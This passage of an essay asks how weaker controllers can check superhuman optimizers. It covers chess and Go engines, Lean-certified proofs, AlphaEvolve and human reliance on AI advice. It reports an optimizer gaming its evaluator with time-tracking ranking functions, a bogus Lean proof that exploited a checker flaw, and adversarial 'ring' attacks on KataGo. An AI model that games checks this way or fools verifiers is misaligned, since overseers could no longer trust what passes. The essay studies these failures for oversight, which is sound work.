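Few controllers have years to study an optimizer's games, so most would rather have an explanation in words. Language models can produce one for any move. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why".

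Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether language models' explanations hold in positions the models haven't seen. They took 100 positions from master games. In each position, one move kept a modest advantage and another lost it. Stockfish 18 played on from both moves to produce a set of good positions and a set of bad ones. A language model saw four of each and had to write a short program that returned True for the good positions and False for the bad ones. The program expressed the model's explanation, such as "Black's king is exposed", in code.

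The researchers then ran each program on 24 unseen positions. Eight were good, eight were bad, and eight began like the good ones but included a later mistake that lost the advantage. The explanation's score was its accuracy on the group it handled worst.

The eight models tested, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged between 3% and 17%. Many explanations picked out irrelevant details. One from Fable 5 checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. This fitted the examples the model had seen but was also true of every position with the later mistake, so the explanation scored zero.

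Press and Golubev got better results with a method called BinProp. A model first proposes general chess ideas as programs, and BinProp keeps those that are true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp selects ideas that both distinguish winning positions from losing ones in general and fit the examples at hand. Scores rose for every model, to between 17% and 30%.

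These scores are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure the share of explanations that are correct. A program that returned True or False at random would average about 35%, more than any of the models. Random answers get roughly half of each group right, whereas a program based on a real chess idea often gives the same answer for a whole group of similar positions and can get them all wrong.

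Fifteen titled players also compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred BinProp's 60% of the time, but the 95% range runs from 48.5% to 71%, so the preference could be chance. When two of them judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63% of the time, and tossing coins would have produced 50%. If chess masters can't agree on which explanation is better, a weak controller has little chance of judging one by how convincing it sounds. (Whether explanations make people accept bad advice more often is a separate problem.)

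Cui and colleagues instead measured whether a description helps a player. A language model described Stockfish's strategy for a puzzle, and a player then used the description to solve it. At each turn the researchers tried up to three replies by the opponent and continued with the one the player handled worst. This matters because a description that covers the expected line can be useless once the opponent leaves it.

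In tests on 100 puzzles with language models as players, the descriptions improved play, but usually by less than the tree of moves they were based on. Naming relevant concepts, such as a fork, typically helped little, because a name doesn't specify the next move. A controller that wants to act on an engine's plan may therefore be better off with the moves themselves, if it can read them. Cui and colleagues found the descriptions useful to human players as well.

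Other researchers check only the verdict on a move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) describes a score for whether a language model's commentary agrees with the engine that a move is good or bad. Commentary can score well even if it gives the wrong reason. The score leaves out 60 of 325 positions where the move was only a moderate inaccuracy, because human annotators often disagree with the engine about those.

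None of these tests shows that an explanation matches what the engine computed, and Press and Golubev explicitly do not claim that theirs does. Stockfish chooses a move by comparing scores from millions of positions, so there may be no short reason for an explanation to match. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, a language model that chooses moves and explains them. This avoids the need for a separate interpreter, but a model can still give a reason that played no part in its choice.

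### Knowing where the engine goes wrong

Even a correct account of an engine's mechanism may not be enough to predict its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, again without search. They identified the move each layer would have produced if the later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, the network had the winning move at an intermediate layer but later replaced it with a worse one. Some of the discarded moves led to immediate checkmate.

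The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in these puzzles, but the last layers overrode it in favour of safer play. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of those with a dropped solution involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. To test the explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. In a separate collection of 8,648 puzzles with dropped solutions, this recovered the solution in 71.7% of cases.

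A controller that knows about this bias can expect the network to be unreliable when the best move is a sacrifice, and can give the engine more time to search there. Sandmann and colleagues found that enough search recovers the solutions the network dropped. The controller can also check the network's own estimate of who will win, which in 97% of these puzzles rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

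But the same adjustment also got 129 puzzles in the general set wrong that the network had been getting right, while solving 519 that the network had been getting wrong. If a controller had used it to override the network, about 80% of the overrides that mattered would have been improvements, and that was on puzzles, where sacrifices win far more often than in ordinary games. A controller who knows that the network is too cautious still can't tell whether a particular cautious move is a mistake without checking the move itself, with a deeper search or a certificate.

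## Can a controller check an answer it could not have found?

A controller that can neither predict nor explain an optimizer's choice may still be able to check it, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

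The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the counterexample is 216 characters long. The counterexample is a map from three-dimensional space to itself that has a constant determinant and no inverse. Mathematicians had worked on the problem since 1939, but anyone with an algebra program can check the answer in seconds. The program computes the determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same point.

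### Mate in five

Suppose a chess engine reports that White can force checkmate in five moves. Black has four turns before the mate, so with at most 30 legal replies at each turn, Black can play in at most 30⁴ = 810,000 ways. The engine can supply a certificate that lists one White move for each position those replies can produce. A simple program can then play through every line and check that each one ends in checkmate by White's fifth move. The program has to implement the rules of chess, but it doesn't have to evaluate which moves are good.

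Finding the mate is harder because White has choices too. If White also has 30 options on each of five moves, there are 30⁹ lines, or about 20 trillion, which is 24 million times the 810,000 the checker has to examine. Pruning saves the engine much of this work. The checker usually has fewer lines to examine too, since a player in check often has only a few legal moves. With three replies at each turn there are 81 lines, which a patient club player could check on a board.

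Longer mates quickly become harder to check. In a mate in ten, Black has nine turns, and if each allows 30 replies, there are about 20 trillion lines. The claim of mate may therefore be true but have a certificate too long for anyone to use.

If the engine instead reports that White is slightly better, at +30 centipawns, there is no certificate to check. With perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and +30 is an estimate that corresponds to none of these. A forced win for Black would refute it, but no set of lines can confirm it. Most of an engine's decisions also come without a certificate. The controller can search deeper or run a second engine, and agreement is some reassurance. But engines can share a blind spot, as they did when Edwards's engines rejected his bishop move against Lobanov for days.

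Endgame tables are harder to check than a short forced mate but easier to check than an estimate. A program builds them by working backwards from every possible checkmate, so their results are exact. But some wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves, and nobody could go through all of the losing side's replies. The user has to trust that the program was correct and that the files haven't been corrupted since.

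A user can check a chess endgame table one entry at a time. If the table lists a position as mate in 40 for White, some White move must lead to a position where every Black reply allows mate in 39 or fewer. Checking this requires looking only one move ahead for each side. However, the tables cover hundreds of trillions of positions, so a few thousand successful checks leave almost all of them untested. It is better evidence if independently written programs produce the same tables.

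### Fields where the check is built in

Some fields have a way to check almost any claim people care about. In the proof assistant Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A fairly small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. The proof serves the same purpose as the list of moves in the mate in five, but it can also use a general argument to cover infinitely many cases.

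Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a different kind of check. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's task as finding the program that gets the highest score from an automatic evaluator. Gemini models propose changes to a program, the evaluator scores each version, and the system builds on those that score well. AlphaEvolve therefore counts as a narrow optimizer, even though general models make the proposals. Users have applied it to tasks including data-centre scheduling and matrix multiplication. The method works only in fields where somebody can write an evaluator.

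An evaluator's score establishes less than a proof does. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example in which programs propose the centres of circles and an evaluator computes the radius those centres allow. A high score shows that one arrangement works, but not that it is optimal or that the same pattern works for other numbers of circles. A mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the real problem, interpret the results and prove the general theorem.

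### What Lean established and what people did

General-purpose models found the proofs that follow. They are evidence about checking, and they reveal little about how well people direct narrow optimizers.

One of the proofs settled the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps some line into itself. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem asked whether every bounded linear operator on such a space similarly maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 14 November 2026, an internal Claude model found an operator that does not.

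*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) says that Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and helped to improve the writing. The company published the result on 2 December as a five-page paper with a Lean proof, which has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms. Two outside checkers accepted the proof's main theorems.

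The problem's history shows why such a check is valuable. In 2013 two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced a proof of the opposite answer. A gap came to light within days, and they withdrew the proof. Per Enflo also claimed the opposite answer in 2023, and other mathematicians never validated his proof.

Lean cannot confirm that the formal theorem has the same meaning as the paper's theorem. Anthropic acknowledges this in its files and lists differences between the two. For example, the Lean version builds the operator as a limit in a weaker sense, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. Somebody had to read both versions to know that these differences concern how the result is proved rather than the result itself.

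Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checked the proof's final statement. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers. They also expanded every definition in the theorem to make sure it concerned Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, where counterexamples had been known since the 1980s. When they removed the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, Lean rejected the proof. The auditors had to understand the definitions, but did not need to be able to find the operator.

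The second proof, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a path along a polyhedron's edges can join any two corners in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Nobody can check a counterexample this large by inspecting it, as one can with the Jacobian map, so the only usable certificate is a proof about the polyhedron.

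Huiberts, who works on optimization, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. That seems a reasonable way to use one. But Huiberts judged the practical relevance limited, because the conjecture describes an idealised form of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, and real software works differently. Lean does not help with that judgement. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that a colleague was planning an online seminar to study the new results. Kalai had led a public collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, so even people who knew the problem well had to learn why it was false.

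Many AI-found results have no such certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on Lance Fortnow's site, lists papers from an unreleased OpenAI model and quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". To check the unformalized results, people have to read the arguments or wait for a formal version.

### Can the checker be wrong?

A formal proof can be far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026, Claude agents took a little under two weeks to write a Lean proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. It reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so a reader could check that short statement and leave the rest to Lean. noze's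 *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of newer results in which a reader similarly has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

This works only if the checker is sound. A month later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed an invalid proof of the same theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that Lean also appeared to accept. The security firm had found that, in an extreme case, Lean's definition of a text operation gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original text. Together, the two results implied that an empty string was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

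The fault was outside the kernel. The bogus proof required Lean to trust compiled code as well, which appeared as an extra axiom when the user listed the proof's dependencies. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. A controller that looks only for Lean's tick mark could have accepted the bogus proof. A controller can protect itself by listing the axioms and running an independently written checker, as the Go Check Yourself auditors did.

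### Checked without being understood

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because authors can now submit results they do not understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that make progress on important problems, even for people who don't know the problem or the field. Such authors might not be able to answer basic questions about their own theorem.

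Every submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* calls for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, its context, the main ideas and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a listed author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

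The STOC committee calls these rules experiments. The video is a weaker test than a live talk with questions, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. But it still requires an explanation, which a Lean certificate doesn't supply. The committee also made submissions public, put the authors' names on them and limited each author to five. It had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's public list has 1,665.

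A controller does not always need to understand the answer. Checking the certificate is enough to learn whether the Hirsch conjecture is true, but someone who wants to adapt the construction or decide what to work on next also needs to understand it.

### Passing the check and missing the point

A check confirms that an answer meets the written goal, but an optimizer can meet that goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) documents a case with AlphaEvolve. The project concerned a procedure that repairs the singular points of a geometric shape, such as sharp corners, through a series of steps called "blow-ups". Mathematicians would like a ranking of shapes that keeps falling as the procedure runs, because it could help prove that the procedure always finishes.

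The researchers had AlphaEvolve search for a ranking function and scored each candidate on whether its value fell when it should. In the first few runs, some candidates used information that only tracked time, such as the number of new surfaces the procedure had created. Because that number grows as the procedure runs, a function that subtracts it can keep falling even if the shape is not improving. Such a function passes the test but gives no reason to think the procedure will end.

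The evaluator had worked as written, and running it again would have produced the same score. People recognised the problem because they knew what the ranking was for. They then spent more time revising the scoring and related design choices than on any other part of the project.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports other examples from AlphaEvolve. One problem was an evaluator that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold for the whole function. If a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, the search can find one that is negative between them.

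A theorem can fail in the same way when somebody translates it into Lean. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists missing assumptions and substituted goals among the common errors, and notes that they have occurred in formal versions of Paul Erdős's problems. Some of these errors come from small conventions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) points out that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean's kernel would therefore correctly accept a proof that n − 5 is never negative for any natural number n.

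Asking the model to review its own translation may not help. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistics, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the proof stays unfinished. An unfinished proof at least warns that the statement may be false, since a sound system cannot prove a false statement, but there is no such warning when a translation is true and easier to prove than the intended theorem.

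### Checking part of the answer

Most tasks have neither a kernel nor an evaluator that covers everything that matters. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes that a person question a language model's answer through a series of small checks. The person doesn't need access to the model's internals or an explanation of how it reached the answer. Each passed check counts as evidence, and the person accepts the answer once the evidence reaches a threshold. The person rejects it if any check fails or the allotted rounds run out.

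The main assumption is that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. Zhang and colleagues use a conference schedule as an example. If the schedule has J requirements and at least one conflict, checking one requirement at random finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J, which can be very small. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would have to check 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. If 20 requirements were in conflict, 27 checks would be enough.

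Sampling works much better when a single error affects many of the possible checks. Suppose a model outputs a matrix C as the product of A and B. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results will differ for at least half of the possible lists, so ten such checks miss an error less than once in a thousand. This method depends on having a test that spreads errors in this way, and nobody has one for an answer such as a business plan.

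People also make mistakes while checking, so each extra round gives them another chance to reject a true claim. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim survives ten rounds about 82% of the time and 27 rounds only 58%. Zhang and colleagues prove that their limit on false acceptance holds against any strategy by the model, but only if the user can supply correct figures for both kinds of error. Their simulations used language models in place of people. Answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

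Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes that people stop reading every change an AI agent makes to a program. They would instead review the project's decisions and contracts (what each part promises to the others), and automatic checks would compare every change with those records. The argument starts from changes that an agent bases on outdated information. The number of these that escape review is

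r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρd),

where r is the number of changes, s the chance that a piece of information is outdated, k the number of pieces each change relies on, ρ the share of changes that people read and d the chance that a reader catches the problem.

Suppose people can read 50 changes a day. With Gholinejad's illustrative values of 5% for s, 5 for k and 80% for d, about two such changes go undetected each day if the agent makes 50. If it makes 500, people can read only a tenth of them, and about 104 such changes go undetected. An automatic check that covers all 500 and catches 90% of such changes would reduce this to about 11.

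These figures come from a model, and Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from the software built on the idea. The proposal assumes that the records are short, stable and few enough for people to judge, an assumption Gholinejad labels as opinion. It also assumes that somebody keeps them current, which a survey of 452 popular code repositories gives some reason to doubt. Nearly half of the repositories had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations in the code, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations could not be found.

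*AI4SLT* also recommends reviewing the specification for theorems, but Lean then checks exactly whether the proof fits the statement. The software version has no equivalent guarantee. In its first release, the coding agent itself reviews each change against the records, so the people in charge still depend partly on the agent they are trying to check.

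## What mistakes do superhuman systems still make, and who finds them?

Most of an optimizer's decisions come without a certificate, so a controller needs some idea of when the optimizer is likely to be wrong. A high rating doesn't remove this need, because ratings measure average results. An engine can be far stronger than any human and still misjudge one kind of position almost every time, if that kind is rare in ordinary games.

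A weak controller has its best chance of helping when all of an engine's mistakes involve one recognisable pattern, because it only has to detect that pattern and can leave every other move alone. If the engine instead makes one mistake in 1,000 moves at random, the controller can't identify the bad move.

### How to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professionals' moves, combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

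In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started with an early version of KataGo. They moved to stronger versions as the adversary improved, then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

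The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing it. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which found a different weakness. This adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
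|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public, a Go server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It chose its moves on the assumption that opponents would play like KataGo, which may have lost it some games, though the researchers doubt this mattered much. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single rating scale can represent all of these results.

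Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without computer help, winning 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent.

By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. He had five hours a game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones were worth about 17 points. In the second game Shin chose an opening that left less open space, so that KataGo had fewer chances to catch up. The comparison is rough, because Pelrine and Shin played different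 versions of KataGo years apart. But knowing one flaw seems to have helped Pelrine far more than being the top-ranked player helped Shin.

### Why the flaw is hard to remove

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each:

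| Defence | New adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to KataGo's training (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, alternating between attacker and defender | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The third defence replaced KataGo's standard network with a transformer to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. The standard network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might prevent it from recognising a large ring. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, since a program that only plays itself may never explore positions with large rings. Attackers have also used rings to beat several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

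The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in 4% at 4,096. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that mixing the two types of network cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they tested this on 24 existing games, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that an adversary trained against the mixed network would do better.

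Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, a KataGo developer explains that the same shape is harmless in almost all ordinary games. The network's predictions don't change when the repetition rule does, so it seems never to have learned that the rule can matter there.

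In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu describes the ring problem as still unsolved. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But rings vary in size, number of liberties and contents, and some combinations still fool the network. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of each variation.

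### Finding a flaw and noticing it in time

People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these flaws before they did. Finding the ring attack took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about six years. A person could then learn the attack by reading the adversary's games.

Defending against it is even easier, if one knows when to act. Tseng and colleagues ask whether a person of ordinary skill could consistently do better than the program by taking over at certain moments. Against the ring attacks, an amateur could do so virtually every time, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. But the test relies on an all-knowing observer to choose those moments, which a real controller would have to notice on its own.

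KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gives little warning of a loss. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it. In 25 games that KataGo lost while using 10 million search visits per move, its last chance to save the game came on average 8.4 moves before the capture. A controller therefore has to watch the board for rings instead of waiting for the estimate to fall.

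More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits, and it found a winning move in eight of them at 500,000 visits. In five other positions, from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time at a billion visits.

Knowing about rings helps a great deal against opponents who have learned the attack but little against others, because the positions seldom arise unless an opponent aims for them.

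### Fortresses

Chess engines have a systematic weakness with fortresses, positions in which one side is far behind in material but the other has no way to break in. This weakness can appear without anyone aiming for it. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a fortress from a 1970 game, in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight and Arshak Petrosian took the queen. The pawns then locked together, and Petrosian's queen could get past them only through h3. Hazai gave up a pawn to block that route, and the game was drawn. Petrosian could have won by delaying the capture of the queen.

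An engine can miss this because no line loses material, so it still scores the position at the end of each line as a large advantage. The fifty-move rule would eventually produce a draw, but only after 100 plies, which is usually far deeper than the engine searches.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and scored its advantage at seven pawns. The score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, although three pawns normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. A network that Monroe and Chalmers had trained put the chance of a draw at 76% without any search. They chose the game to show their network's strengths, but it wasn't a unique case. In April 2025 Stockfish scored another position against Leela as almost certainly won. Leela gave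 up its queen to build a fortress and drew. (Stockfish still won the match.)

The newest engines may judge fortresses better. The Stockfish team described the evaluation of fortresses in version 18, released in 2026, as "significantly better" than before but gave no figures. Its announcement of Stockfish 19 later that year did not mention fortresses, so it is unclear how often current engines still misjudge them.

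Fortresses can be hard for people too. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a DeepMind paper, includes several in a set of difficult test positions. Its notes describe one as familiar to human players but strangely hard to visualise because of the extra material on the board.

A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong move. Datta's *CHESS#1244* describes a locked position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which Black has a huge material advantage but cannot make progress. Engines score it as winning for Black, yet when they play White they find the right moves and draw. The error does more harm to the side that is ahead, which may enter a fortress when another move would have won, as Petrosian did. A controller therefore has to recognise the fortress before the exchange that creates it.

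Playing through an engine's line can help people find its mistakes. The essay *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes players who spent hours on a position and found that one line led to a fortress, where their extra pawns were useless. The engine's evaluation differed from their answer, but when they went through its line move by move, it ended in a draw. The essay also claims that Leela does no better than other engines on such positions. The two games above suggest otherwise, though this may depend on the fortress.

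### The move that Houdini missed

A controller who doesn't know an engine's weaknesses can still compare it with another engine. A game from the 2014 Freestyle Battle shows how the comparison can go wrong. Erdogan Günes ("Erdo") played Black against William Fuller ("Takker"), both as centaurs. On move 34, Black could have won with a queen check, 34...Qh4+. The main idea was to advance a pawn while White captured a rook, a sacrifice that would pay off only about ten moves later.

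Several engines scored the check as level or worse. Günes trusted them and spent three and a half minutes on the move before playing 34...Ra4, which led to an equal ending. Nickel reports how long different engines later took to find the winning idea:

| Engine | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Stockfish DD | 3 minutes |
| Rybka 4 | 5 minutes |
| Komodo | about 7 minutes |
| Fritz 14 | 11 minutes |
| Houdini 4 | 80 minutes |

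Even after 80 minutes, Houdini gave Black an advantage of only 0.07 pawns. After 100 minutes this had risen to 0.55.

On these figures, only Stockfish would have found the check in the time Günes spent. If he had run all five engines and followed the majority, he would still have missed the win. The disagreement would have helped only if he had investigated it.

Investigating would have been quick. When the testers entered the check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute and, half a minute later, scored Black more than two pawns ahead. Fuller had noticed the check in Komodo's analysis while Günes was still thinking. His Komodo was faster than the one in the test, probably because it had stored analysis from earlier in the game.

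### When a second engine helps

A second engine can catch the first one's errors only where it doesn't make the same errors itself. Suppose two engines each judge whether 10,000 positions are winning, and each misjudges 200 of them, or 2%. If their errors are independent, the second engine will also misjudge about 2% of the first one's 200 errors, or four positions. But if they share a weakness, it might misjudge 60% of those 200, or 120 positions.

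| | Independent errors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,604 | 9,720 |
| The engines disagree | 392 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 120 |
| Chance of error when they agree | 0.04% | 1.2% |

With independent errors, agreement between the engines cuts the chance of error from 2% to 0.04%. With the shared weakness, agreement cuts it only to 1.2%, about 30 times the rate with independent errors, and the second engine exposes just 80 of the first one's 200 errors instead of 196. In both cases each engine is right in half of the disagreements, so the controller still has to work out which one to believe, but the comparison narrows the search to a few hundred positions.

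Real engines fall between these cases. The adversary trained against KataGo won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, so the two programs don't fail in exactly the same positions. But Pelrine beat both with the ring strategy, so when both evaluate a ring as safe, that is only weak evidence that it is.

Stockfish and Leela have also become less independent of each other. According to the Stockfish 19 announcement, Stockfish's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. Stockfish may have learned some of Leela's mistakes this way. The two still search differently, and nobody seems to have measured how much their errors overlap. But their agreement is probably weaker evidence that they are right than it was when Stockfish used scoring rules written by people.

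A controller choosing a second engine to check the first should therefore consider how the two differ as well as how strong the second one is. Rybka 4 was already out of fashion in 2014, yet it found Günes's missed win 16 times as fast as Houdini. For the same reason, an amateur who knows about rings can be a useful check on KataGo, despite being much worse at nearly everything else in Go.

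## Do people reject machine advice at the right times?

An amateur who knows about ring attacks improves KataGo's results only if they step in when a ring appears and leave its other moves alone. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. They have run hundreds of experiments on how people use machine advice, mostly in fields where the gap between person and machine is much smaller than in Go or chess.

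### Measuring reliance with two rates

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes an approach that uses two rates. A person answers a question, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who started with a correct answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

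Suppose a person and a machine answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right 80% of the time, the person 60%, and their errors are independent. The machine alone is right on 320 questions and the person alone on 120. If the person never changes an answer that the machine agrees with, the two together beat the machine only if

self-reliance × 120 > (1 − AI reliance) × 320.

The override rule can be restated in terms that an experiment can measure. A person who accepts correct advice 70% of the time loses 96 answers that the machine had right. To make up for this, they have to keep 80% of the 120 answers that they had right and the machine had wrong. If they accept correct advice 90% of the time, they only have to keep 27%.

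### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists have found that people both accept bad machine advice and reject good advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task. Some of them had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. They did worse at monitoring than people without the computer. They showed automation bias by missing events that the computer failed to flag and by following its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

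The opposite error is algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person.

More recent experiments have found that bad advice from chatbots has strong effects. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one in which people's accuracy fell to about 31% when the chatbot was wrong. Having access to the chatbot also made them more confident, whether or not it was right. People who trusted technology more were more likely to follow bad advice, and people who enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to.

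Over-reliance can be reasonable given what the person knows. Collins's *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* describes an experiment whose participants had good reason to believe that an AI was 85% accurate. The researchers then reversed eight of its predictions, so it was right in only 58% of the test cases. Participants were reasonable to follow a system that appeared to be 85% accurate, so the experiment is poor evidence that people trust machines too much.

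### When the team does worse than its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation. The first row below compares the team with the human alone, and the other rows compare it with the human or the AI, whichever did better alone.

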